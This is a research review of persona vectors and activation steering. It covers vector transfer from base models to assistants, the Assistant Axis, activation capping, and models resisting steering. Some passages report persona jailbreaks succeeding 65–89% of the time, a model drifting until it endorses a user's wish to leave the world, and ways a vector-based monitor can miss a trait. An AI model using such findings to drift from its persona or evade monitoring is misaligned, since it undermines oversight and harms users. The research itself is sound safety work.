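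**h** ← **h** + *c* μ **v** / ‖**v**‖

Dividing by ‖**v**‖ removes the vector's length in the source model. μ is the average length of the target model's activations at the chosen layer, measured at the last prompt token, so *c* is the length of the added vector as a fraction of μ. Scaled to length 1, the three-number sycophancy vector is (0.8, 0, 0.6). If μ is 10, *c* = 0.5 adds (4, 0, 3), which has a length of 5. If μ is 20, the same *c* adds (8, 0, 6). Subbiah and colleagues' very different coefficients for Qwen and Llama would be easier to compare in this form.

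Scaling removes differences in activation size, but two models can still respond very differently to steering of the same relative strength. The researchers had to choose new coefficients for the assistants. The largest change was for impoliteness in Apertus-8B, the model they used to repeat the study, where *c* rose from 0.15 for the base model to 0.70 for the assistant. A developer who reuses a vector should therefore expect to retune its strength, even with this formula.

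### How early a usable vector appears

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-3's text was too incoherent to extract any vectors. After 8 billion, its text was coherent enough for two of the traits but did not express them. At the next checkpoint, after about 13 billion tokens (0.22% of pretraining), the vectors for three traits raised that checkpoint's own scores by 9.7 points out of 100 for malice, 12.1 for sycophancy and 16.9 for impoliteness. The effect for humour appeared later and stayed weak, at only 5.3 points by the end of pretraining.

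The directions could have existed even earlier, since the method can't find them until the model writes well enough for its responses to pass the judge's filter. After that point, the vectors did not get stronger as the model's writing improved. Some checkpoints that rarely expressed a trait when prompted yielded vectors that worked as well as those from later checkpoints.

The effects did not grow steadily. The sycophancy vector raised the score by 7.2 points at 210 billion tokens, 42.5 at 415 billion and 13.6 at 3 trillion. Some of this variation could be chance because there were only 20 test prompts, so a change between two neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence that the vector's effect really changed.

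As a control, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered five of the checkpoints at the same strength with random vectors and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. The persona vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls. For sycophancy, the control vectors usually lowered the score slightly, so strong steering in an arbitrary direction does not by itself make this model more sycophantic.

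### From the base model to the assistant

The table shows how many points steering added to the trait score of each of the three post-trained versions, using either vectors extracted from that version or vectors from the final base model.

| Trait | Source of the vector | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final assistant) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malice | Same version | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Malice | Final base model | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
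| Sycophancy | Same version | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophancy | Final base model | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impoliteness | Same version | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impoliteness | Final base model | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humour | Same version | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Humour | Final base model | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

A vector from the base model clearly affects the finished assistant, at least for the first three traits, but much less than the assistant's own vector does.

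The researchers go further and conclude that vectors from very early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant. This holds best for sycophancy, where the vector from 13 billion tokens added 4.7 points, about two-thirds of what the final base-model vector added. The malice vector from the same checkpoint added only 0.09 points, which is too small for a reader to notice. The increase was still statistically significant, probably because the assistant's answers normally show almost no malice. No malice vector from before 210 billion tokens added more than 5 points, and some later ones didn't either. No impoliteness vector had a significant effect until about halfway through pretraining, and no humour vector added even 2 points.

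The general claim holds for sycophancy but is much weaker for the other traits. The random and shuffled controls also came from base checkpoints. Running them on the assistant would show whether effects of a point or less are specific to the trait.

### What DPO changes

Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute most of the suppression of these traits to DPO. Suppression here means that a vector has less effect on the model, not necessarily that the model shows less of the trait without steering.

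All 15 malice vectors from pretraining had less effect on the DPO version than on the SFT version. Vectors extracted from each version itself showed a similar drop, and RLVR changed little afterwards.

For sycophancy, the effect of the vector extracted from the version being steered fell from 41.5 points after SFT to 26.1 after DPO, but 13 of the 15 pretraining vectors worked slightly better after DPO than before it. DPO may have changed the vector that extraction produces, for example by making the model's flattery milder when it is instructed to flatter. It doesn't seem to have made the model less responsive to the pretraining vectors. A developer who extracted a new vector at each stage would therefore report a large drop at DPO, while one who kept a pretraining vector would see almost none. The same discrepancy could arise in character training, some of which also uses DPO.

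For impoliteness, the SFT version's own vector added only 2.5 points, which was not significant. The researchers take this as a sign that polite training examples suppressed the trait. But a vector from the final base model made the same version 20 points more impolite, and one from slightly earlier in pretraining added 36. The two tests used different layers and strengths, which could account for part of the gap. Since the SFT version could be made rude, its own vector's weak effect came at least partly from a failure to extract a good vector. When an assistant doesn't show a trait well enough to yield a vector, one from its base model is worth trying.

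### The replication on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training recipe and data. Its earliest published checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Vectors for malice and impoliteness already worked on that checkpoint, and sycophancy vectors worked reliably a little later.

Transfer to the Apertus assistant depended heavily on the trait:

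- **Sycophancy:** Vectors from the first 1.3 trillion tokens added between 3 and 9 points. The final one added 29.8, about four times as much as in OLMo-3 with the same layer and coefficient. One vector in between, from 2.1 trillion tokens, added only 0.2.
- **Impoliteness:** Nothing from the first 2.1 trillion tokens added more than 9.4 points. From 2.9 trillion on, every vector added more than 20.
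- **Malice:** No vector from any checkpoint added more than 9.2 points, and the one from 2.9 trillion tokens added 0.03.

The researchers describe the malice vectors from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective. The problem seems broader, since even the final vector added only 4.5 points to the assistant's score, compared with 32 on its own base checkpoint. Vectors from the first 1.3 trillion tokens were applied with a coefficient of 0.60, twice the 0.30 used for those from 2.9 trillion on, and one of these early vectors had the largest effect. The results show that none of the malice vectors worked well on the assistant at the strengths used, but not that the vectors improved as pretraining went on.

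The Apertus results therefore support the general finding that a vector can still work after post-training, but a developer couldn't have used the OLMo-3 results to predict which traits' vectors would work best in Apertus. Malice had the largest transferred effect in one assistant and the smallest in the other.

### Comparing a borrowed vector with the target's own

An increase of 7 points is hard to judge without knowing how far the target model can be steered at all. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, use a measure that takes this into account:

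normalised gain = (score with borrowed vectors − score without) / (score with own vectors − score without)

The normalised gain is 1 if the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, 0 if they have no effect, and negative if they reduce performance. If a model solves 20% of problems without steering, 40% with its own vectors and 28% with borrowed ones, the normalised gain is (28 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.4.

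They trained their vectors for mathematical reasoning instead of extracting them from contrasting responses. They added one vector to each layer, froze the model's weights, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the vectors until the model solved more problems. They then swapped the vectors between models of the same family and size and measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Vectors from → used on | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
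|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base → instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Maths → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths → instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

In all three families, vectors carried over much better from the base model to the instruct model than in the other direction, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract a vector early and use it later. Later training may mostly build on what the base model already has, so the base model's vectors keep working, while the instruct model's vectors depend partly on things the base model lacks. But the measure divides by the gain from the target's own vectors, so it can also be high just because that gain is small.

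Transfer between the instruct and maths models was the least reliable. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's own vectors raised accuracy, while vectors from the maths model lowered it by about a third as much, even though the two models have the same architecture and belong to the same family.

A high normalised gain also doesn't show that two models reason in the same way. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement. The vectors they swapped covered every layer and surely did more than this, but part of what carried over could be equally superficial.

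The same calculation gives the base-model vector a normalised gain of 11.3/19.4 = 0.58 for malice, 0.35 for sycophancy and 0.13 for humour on the final OLMo-3 assistant. The gain for impoliteness is 0.47, though the two vectors in that comparison were applied at different layers and strengths. These ratios are rough, but they measure the loss better than the number of significant results does. A developer using the base-model vector for sycophancy would get about a third of the effect of a newly extracted vector.

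### Whether post-training elicits or installs a persona

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. They connect this to the persona selection model, the hypothesis that an assistant is one of many characters a language model learned to simulate before post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training elicits and refines this character, and that users interact with something like a character in a story written by the model.

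*The persona selection model* compares the language model to an actor or author who can portray many characters, drawn from the real people and fictional characters in its training data. This would explain some behaviour that developers never trained for, such as signs of frustration when an assistant struggles with a task. Anthropic's short announcement of the idea, also titled *The persona selection model*, reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, which is a promise that a character based on people might well make.

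If the hypothesis is right, directions for traits should exist in a base model and still affect the assistant trained from it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found both, which supports the hypothesis. However, their finding doesn't rule out that post-training also built a good deal that is new.

As with Gröger and colleagues' trained shifts, successful steering doesn't show that a model uses the direction when nobody steers it. Suppose the later layers of the imaginary three-number model produce more praise when either the first or the second number rises. The base model raises the first number when it writes about a flatterer, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). Post-training then teaches the assistant to flatter users by raising the second number. Adding the old vector still makes the assistant flatter more, and subtracting it makes the assistant flatter less, because the two numbers have the same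 effect on the output. But the assistant's unsteered flattery doesn't use the old direction, so a monitor based on the old vector would never detect it.

A more direct test is to leave the assistant unsteered, remove the component of its activations along the old direction, and see whether it flatters less. In the example, nothing would change. Blank and colleagues ran a similar test on traits learned from number sequences, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues report only the effects of steering a model towards a trait. The four traits in their study are also common in web text, so a base model could easily have learned them. A habit that exists only in assistants, such as a particular way of declining a request, might give a different result. Lu and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct versions of Gemma addresses the same question, but for the assistant persona as a whole.

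*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traces a narrow form of sycophancy to a few attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step. In this form, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the prompt hints at it, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three chat models, resetting eight heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%.

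Gupta and colleagues tested whether post-training had built this behaviour into the heads, which steering alone can't show. They copied the weights that control what these heads attend to and what they pass on from the Llama-3.1-8B base model into its Tulu 3 SFT version. Restoring the base weights should have removed the behaviour if post-training had put it there, but the share of answers that followed the hint barely changed, from 80% to between 81% and 82%. The rest of the model was still the SFT version, so the result applies only to those weights.

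They also found that comparing a base model with an assistant can be badly misleading in the wrong format. In plain text, the Llama-3.1-8B base model switched its answer on 75% of questions and Meta's instruct version on 58%, so post-training had apparently weakened the habit. In a chat format, the base model could barely answer questions at all. It never switched its answer there, while the instruct version switched on 48% of questions, which made it look as if post-training had created the habit.

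Very little training was enough to carry the habit of following hints into the chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no hints in them, the base model followed hints 86% to 94% of the time, more than the SFT version, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code raised the rate to between 81% and 91%. A model is unlikely to learn to defer to users from so few unrelated examples, so it must have had most of the ability already.

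This is good support for elicitation, but only for this one behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues asked open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, resetting the same heads had a much smaller effect. It reversed 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 7%, barely more than random heads did. The flattery that a persona vector is meant to track occurs in open conversation, so it may depend on other parts of the model.

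Later training can still change an elicited trait. In the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models, hints had a stronger effect after the final reinforcement learning stage than after DPO in 12 of 13 comparisons, although that stage wasn't designed to make models more deferential. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made little difference to how most vectors worked. The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different models and measures, but a developer who saw only the steering results might wrongly assume that reinforcement learning has no effect on sycophancy.

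Current evidence suggests that pretraining supplies directions and mechanisms that an assistant can still be made to use after post-training. It is not yet clear how much of the assistant's ordinary character depends on them, and this may well differ between traits.

### Why cosine similarity is a weak guide

Comparing vectors from two stages doesn't work well as a substitute for steering tests. In the OLMo-3 results, the earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the final base model, yet the early sycophancy vector had about two-thirds of the final one's effect on the assistant.

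Some of the change in direction reflects a change in the trait itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a model classify the malicious continuations behind each vector, and found that cruelty for its own sake became more common early in pretraining. Sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid a problem by being indirect, except in Apertus. A vector called "malice" can therefore represent somewhat different kinds of malice at different stages.

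Different prompts can also give different vectors for the same model, as Braun found. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted malice vectors from their usual descriptions of Alex, from dialogues, and from short stories. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, but each could steer the model in the other formats. In dialogues, the story vector raised the malice score by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. Replacing the judge with a model from another developer changed the vectors far less, with similarities of at least 0.93 for the same trait. A cosine similarity of 0.45 between a base-model vector and an assistant's vector could therefore come entirely from the switch from stories about Alex to chat.

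Sinii and colleagues found something similar between layers. Training a vector at almost any layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved the model's maths, but once the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there. Direction still mattered. When they trained new vectors at two layers and forced them to be at right angles to the originals, neither worked as well.

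A high cosine similarity can be just as misleading. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the Llama-3.1-8B base model from those of its Tulu 3 SFT version on multiple-choice questions without hints. Adding this difference to the base model at one layer raised the rate at which it followed hints from 18% to 87%. They then computed the same difference on general prompts other than multiple-choice questions. This second direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the first, but adding it raised the rate only to 28%, an increase about a seventh as large.

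A third direction came from placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question. Its cosine similarity with the effective direction was also about 0.7, and it raised the rate to up to 62%. Two vectors with about the same cosine similarity to an effective one can therefore differ severalfold in the size of their effect.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, rotating a vector by that much in an arbitrary direction left at least half of its effect, but rotating it towards another trait left less than half. The effect depends on which part of the vector changes, and a cosine doesn't measure this. It also doesn't measure length, which may have differed between Gupta and colleagues' directions.

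The developer can test whether the old vector still works on the later model by steering that model with the old vector and with a newly extracted one, tuning the strength of each, and comparing the results. If the old vector is meant for monitoring, the projection of the later model's activations onto it must also rise when the model becomes more sycophantic without steering, for example after fine-tuning on flattering answers.

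## Comparing models with different post-training recipes

A developer can't directly add a vector from a Qwen model to a model from another family, but the two models might still be similar in which traits respond to steering, how strongly they respond, and which traits appear without steering. Researchers test this by running the same procedure on each model and comparing the results. Unlike the OLMo-3 checkpoints that Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered, models from different families share no pretraining, so a difference in their results can have several causes.

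### The same 53 traits in two models

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Nineteen of the traits are generic, such as sycophancy, humour and neuroticism. The others describe how a model might behave as a clinician, as a teacher of young children, or as an agent working on tasks.

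A trait's baseline is its average score, from 0 to 100, without steering. Its gain is how much the score changes at a steering coefficient of 2.5, averaged over the layers tested. A trait counts as natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10. It is steerable if its baseline is below 70, its gain is at least 10, and its score tends to rise with the coefficient at one or more layers. It is intractable if both baseline and gain are low, or if the extraction produces no usable contrast.

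The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

| Traits | Total | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

There are 18 generic traits for gpt-oss because Zeng and colleagues could not extract a vector for "evil". The model refused to write any malicious responses when the word appeared in its system prompt, so there were none to average for that side of the contrast. They later estimated a direction for this trait from a related fine-tuned model.

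Nearly all the difference between the two models is in the generic traits, where the average gain was 21.4 points for Qwen and 11.3 for gpt-oss. The clinician results were almost the same, and the same six traits were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Qwen has relatively weak leanings on generic traits, while OpenAI's post-training gave gpt-oss stronger leanings towards some dispositions and against others.

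Research on prompting makes this plausible. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that post-training concentrates a model's default behaviour and makes it harder to change with prompts, increasingly so as training pressure grows. If the same happens with traits, heavier post-training could weaken the contrast between the responses that persona vectors are extracted from. But that paper studied steering with prompts, not vectors, and the audit includes no version of either model from before its post-training.

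### Why strong defaults leave less room

Scores stop at 100, so a trait with a baseline above 90 cannot reach the 10-point gain that Zeng and colleagues require of a steerable trait. It must count as natural, however well its vector works. A baseline between 70 and 90 leaves room for a gain of only 10 to 30 points. The definitions also don't cover a trait with a high baseline and a gain above 10. Optimism in gpt-oss was such a trait, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, and Zeng and colleagues counted it as steerable.

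For this reason, a small gain on a natural trait doesn't show that the model lacks a usable direction for it. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, because a model that scores 92 for patience has plenty of room to become less patient. Zeng and colleagues did not run subtraction tests systematically, which they list as a limitation.

Some evidence from refusal suggests that steering can weaken a behaviour that is already a strong default. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a refusal vector for each of the three Llama 2 chat models and both added and subtracted it. At every model size, subtracting the vector changed the answers considerably more than adding it. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to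 decrease refusal than to increase it. They tested only refusal, and say that the explanation needs checking on more behaviours.

In the audit, the largest gains were for traits that the models don't show by default. Hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination were among the top five in Qwen, each gaining about 39 to 42 points. In gpt-oss, hyperbole ranked first with a gain of 45.5 points and sycophancy fourth with 32.7. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) likewise lists hallucination, deception and power seeking among the most steerable behaviours. So a sycophancy vector may still affect a model that rarely flatters by default.

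Zeng and colleagues also conclude that the defaults follow the norms post-training aimed at. To support this, they asked a psychologist who had not seen the results which clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, including empathy and trustworthiness. Both models showed six of these by default and none of the ten undesirable ones. The psychologist wanted the seventh, an exploratory stance, only in moderation.

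The agreement is close, but it is based on one expert, and it may reflect the test questions as well as any connection to training. All nine agent traits were natural in both models, and the questions practically called for them. In one question, a teammate proposes leaving a known side effect out of a customer FAQ, and the model has to say how it would respond. Most competent answers would score well for ethical behaviour, whatever the model's post-training recipe.

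Defaults also mattered when Zeng and colleagues steered two traits at once. They tried all 171 pairs of generic traits in Qwen, and in 40 of them, both scores fell more than 20 points below what each vector achieved alone. This happened only among the 120 pairs of two steerable traits. In the other pairs, which included a natural trait, the natural trait sometimes crowded out the other one. The comparison included only three natural traits, so the result may reflect those three more than defaults in general.

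Labels predicted from a model's baseline (unsteered) responses and whether it refused to show the trait matched the full test for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Some of this agreement is built in, because the baseline is half of the label's definition. The prediction is still a useful screen that saves a lot of computing, since the full test took roughly 10 GPU-hours per trait.

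### What else differs between the two models

Zeng and colleagues call the contrast between the models exploratory and name family, size and post-training as confounds. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b come from different companies, differ in parameter count and were trained on different data, so the audit cannot attribute the gap in generic traits to any one difference, and post-training might account for all of it or very little.

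The judge is also a problem, because gpt-oss-20b scored both its own responses and the other model's. In a check on three traits, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini produced similar curves when judging responses from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That check can't detect a bias that appears only when gpt-oss-20b scores its own responses. If it rated its own ordinary tone as slightly more assertive or less neurotic than another judge would, some traits could cross a threshold.

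The gain is an average over layers, which could also favour one model. A trait that gains 40 points at one layer and nothing at four others has a gain of 8 and counts as intractable if its baseline is low. The layer that worked best was most often layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss.

Using only the strongest coefficient makes this worse. Bas and Novak found that a trait score often peaks at a moderate coefficient and then falls. Adding the humour vector to gpt-oss lowered its humour score by 27.4 points on average. The coefficient of 2.5 may have been far too strong, or the vector may have been poor. Both models also received the same coefficients, with no correction for the typical size of their activations.

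Moving the gain threshold from 10 to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to 10 traits in a model. Qwen had more steerable generic traits than gpt-oss at every threshold, so this difference between the models is more reliable than the label of any single trait.

Which model appears more steerable can depend on the steering method, so comparing models with only one method can mislead. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the traits from Chen and colleagues' work, and compared trait scores where coherence was 80 out of 100. With the plain difference of means, Qwen averaged 74.8 and Llama 49.8. With a method that imitates the effect of a prompt, Qwen averaged 87.2 and Llama 99.1.

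A model can also respond as strongly to the wrong steering vectors as to the right one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this with vectors that make a model carry out simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four other directions of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors that should not have made the model do the task had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction had an effect of 0.18.

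This matters for the audit because Zeng and colleagues did not run control vectors of equal length. Some of Qwen's 16 steerable traits could reflect a general sensitivity to large vectors added along meaningful directions. This explanation is a guess, since the word-task experiment measured different behaviours and did not test persona vectors, but a developer could check it with the shuffled vectors described earlier.

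Two models can differ in how strongly steering affects them and still agree on which concepts steer best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied each model's final output step to its activations at earlier layers and recorded how often the correct next word was already the top prediction. The better a concept did on this measure, the better its difference of means could steer the model. Scores from a small Qwen model (about 1.5 billion parameters) predicted how well the same concepts would steer Llama-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The concepts all had single-word answers, such as which continent a country is in, so the result may not extend to flattery. But it suggests that a small model can help a developer rank what to try first on another model, even if it is little help in predicting how strong the effect will be.

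### An axis that several models share

Lu and colleagues studied how a model's default persona relates to all the other characters it can play, and whether this relationship is the same in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, such as reviewer, gamer, ghost and hive. They used five system prompts for each role and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge sorted the responses by how fully the model had taken on the character. For each role, they then averaged the activations from responses where it had done so, much as for a persona vector. Finally, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

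To compare components between models, the researchers measured how closely each role's vector aligned with a component in each of two models, then correlated the two lists. For the first component, every correlation was above 0.92. Characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end of this component. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, very close to the models' default responses.

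The three models were most alike on the first component, which captures the broadest distinction, and grew less alike on the second and third, which capture finer ones. Qwen's and Llama's second components had a correlation of 0.89, and both ran roughly from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers. Gemma's second component ran from informal to systematic roles, and its correlation with the others was below 0.61. Qwen's and Llama's third components had a correlation of 0.56, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

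Part of the agreement between the three models may come from the list of roles. All three played the same characters and answered the same questions, and any competent model is likely to show a large difference between leviathans and consultants. The position of the default persona is more informative. It was at one extreme of the first component, which the list didn't guarantee, and somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

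Lu and colleagues use this finding to define the Assistant Axis, which they compute as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean activation for default responses − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

At the middle layer of each model, this vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. The researchers recommend using the vector instead of the component for other models, where characters might vary mainly in some other way.

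Adding or subtracting the axis confirmed that it affects behaviour. Steering away from the Assistant end made all three models more likely to give up their identity as an AI and become the character in the prompt. Qwen tended to invent a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Steering along the axis can therefore have different effects in different models, even though it orders characters almost identically in all three.

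### How much of the axis comes from pretraining

Gemma 2 27B is available as both a base model and an instruct model, so Lu and colleagues could check whether post-training had created these components. They ran the instruct model's responses through the base model, computed role vectors from the base model's activations, and obtained nearly identical components. They conclude that the main ways characters differ are probably already present after pretraining.

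Both models were given the same text, though, and text about ghosts differs from text by consultants whichever model processes it. The result therefore shows that the base model represents these differences, but not that it would play the characters in the same way if it wrote the responses itself.

In a steering test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the corresponding base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction was therefore already associated with helpful people in general before post-training. They think that other associations, such as being an AI, came later.

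This fits the persona selection model, and so does *Story Imprinting* (2026), which fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about people. The assistant took on traits of characters who resembled it, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant.

However, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found a sharper boundary between role-play and storytelling using a finer-grained method, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features that each ideally respond to one recognisable concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant's ordinary responses shared 45, 27 and 34 features with its role-play at the three layers tested, but only 0, 2 and 4 with its stories. The main experiments, on a Gemma model, found a weaker version of the same contrast. Many of the assistant's usual features therefore seem to stay active when a chat model plays a pirate, whereas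 telling a story about a pirate uses mostly other features. A vector extracted from role-play may include some of these assistant features, which are the ones most likely to depend on post-training.

### Drift and activation capping

The Assistant Axis can also measure whether a model stays in its default persona. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked the projection of each reply onto the axis. All three models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks. They moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind.

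Moving away from the Assistant is not harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many roles, the projection correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end.

Activation capping is meant to prevent this drift. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, but capping intervenes only when the projection onto the axis falls below a minimum, τ:

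**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

Here **v** is the axis scaled to length 1. If τ is 3 and the projection is 4, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the formula adds 2**v**, which raises the projection to 3. The researchers set τ to about the model's usual projection and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability.

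They conclude from these results that post-training moves a model to one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. The clearest support is that persona jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same harmful questions without a persona.

"Loosely" has no fixed scale, however, and some of their evidence points the other way. A model's position depended mainly on the latest user message and hardly at all on how far it had already moved, so it could return towards the Assistant when the conversation allowed it. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker who dealt in insider information, but a few ordinary requests for explanations brought it back towards the Assistant. It then refused the next harmful question about half the time.

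All three are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and none was a frontier model. Lu and colleagues also turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. It is therefore unclear how tightly other post-training recipes hold a model to its persona. Lu and colleagues suggest testing frontier and reasoning models next.

### Models that recover in mid-response

Some models partly undo steering while they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models simple requests for explanations and steered each model with a feature unrelated to the request. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model started to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and began a mostly correct explanation.

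The researchers set the strength of each vector so that the first attempt would average 30 points out of 100. They then counted the responses in which the model openly started again and did better. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of about 4,900 responses. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, did so in less than 1% of theirs. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

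Off-topic text in its own response is enough to make Llama restart, so the experiments don't support the idea that it restarts because it detects the steering inside itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than when they steered it. It is harder to explain why, with steering on throughout, the model kept to the topic much better after a restart (scoring 54.5) than when the researchers gave it a good opening of the same length (30.4).

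Training also made models better at noticing a problem without making them better at recovering from it. After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often but was no more likely to succeed when it did. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to detect steering and found that they were no better at resisting it on factual questions, and may have become more susceptible.

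A developer could make recovery more or less common by accident. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Many assistants have similar instructions in their system prompts, and these might weaken helpful steering as well as harmful steering.

The 3.8% figure could understate resistance because it counts only explicit corrections. It could also overstate resistance to persona vectors. A model steered towards body positions gives an answer about the wrong subject, which is an obvious error to correct, whereas a model steered towards flattery can still answer the question, only more flatteringly, and there may be nothing to correct. McKenzie and colleagues leave the study of steering that affects honesty or safety to future work.

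Lu and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B and two other models along the Assistant Axis. Of the three, Llama-3.3-70B gave up its default persona most readily, and activation capping worked on it. Whatever lets it recover from off-topic steering does not make it hard to steer in general.

### Whether steering weakens in stronger models

The online essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that results like these are an early sign of a wider problem. Steering works only within a range of vector strengths. If the vector is too weak, the model recovers, and if it is too strong, the model becomes incoherent. More capable models should be better at noticing and correcting odd text, which raises the minimum strength needed. If the maximum usable strength doesn't rise as fast, the range shrinks and eventually disappears.

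Braun describes the same two limits on steering strength but gives a different reason for the lower one. Steering has to be strong enough to override the model's default behavior, and weak enough to keep its activations within their normal range. On this account, a model with stronger defaults would need stronger steering even if it didn't detect the steering. Stronger defaults could come from greater size, or equally from more post-training.

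The essay includes a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models, using a vector extracted from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" to try to make them say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while still solving simple coding problems. The largest models became incoherent before they ever called the bird an owl. Two more questions, tested on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

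This is weak evidence about traits. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which makes them harder to override with one vector, but a sycophantic tone has no such store of facts behind it. Commenters objected that the experiment used the most basic form of steering, and one recommended steering more layers. Another wondered whether Google's safety training had made the models harder to steer. The author thinks it unlikely that Google did this on purpose, but an unintended effect of training would produce the same results.

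Ali and colleagues found a similar decline for refusal in the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They summarise it with a formula for the peak effect, *y*, in terms of the number of parameters in billions, *x*:

*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42*x*)

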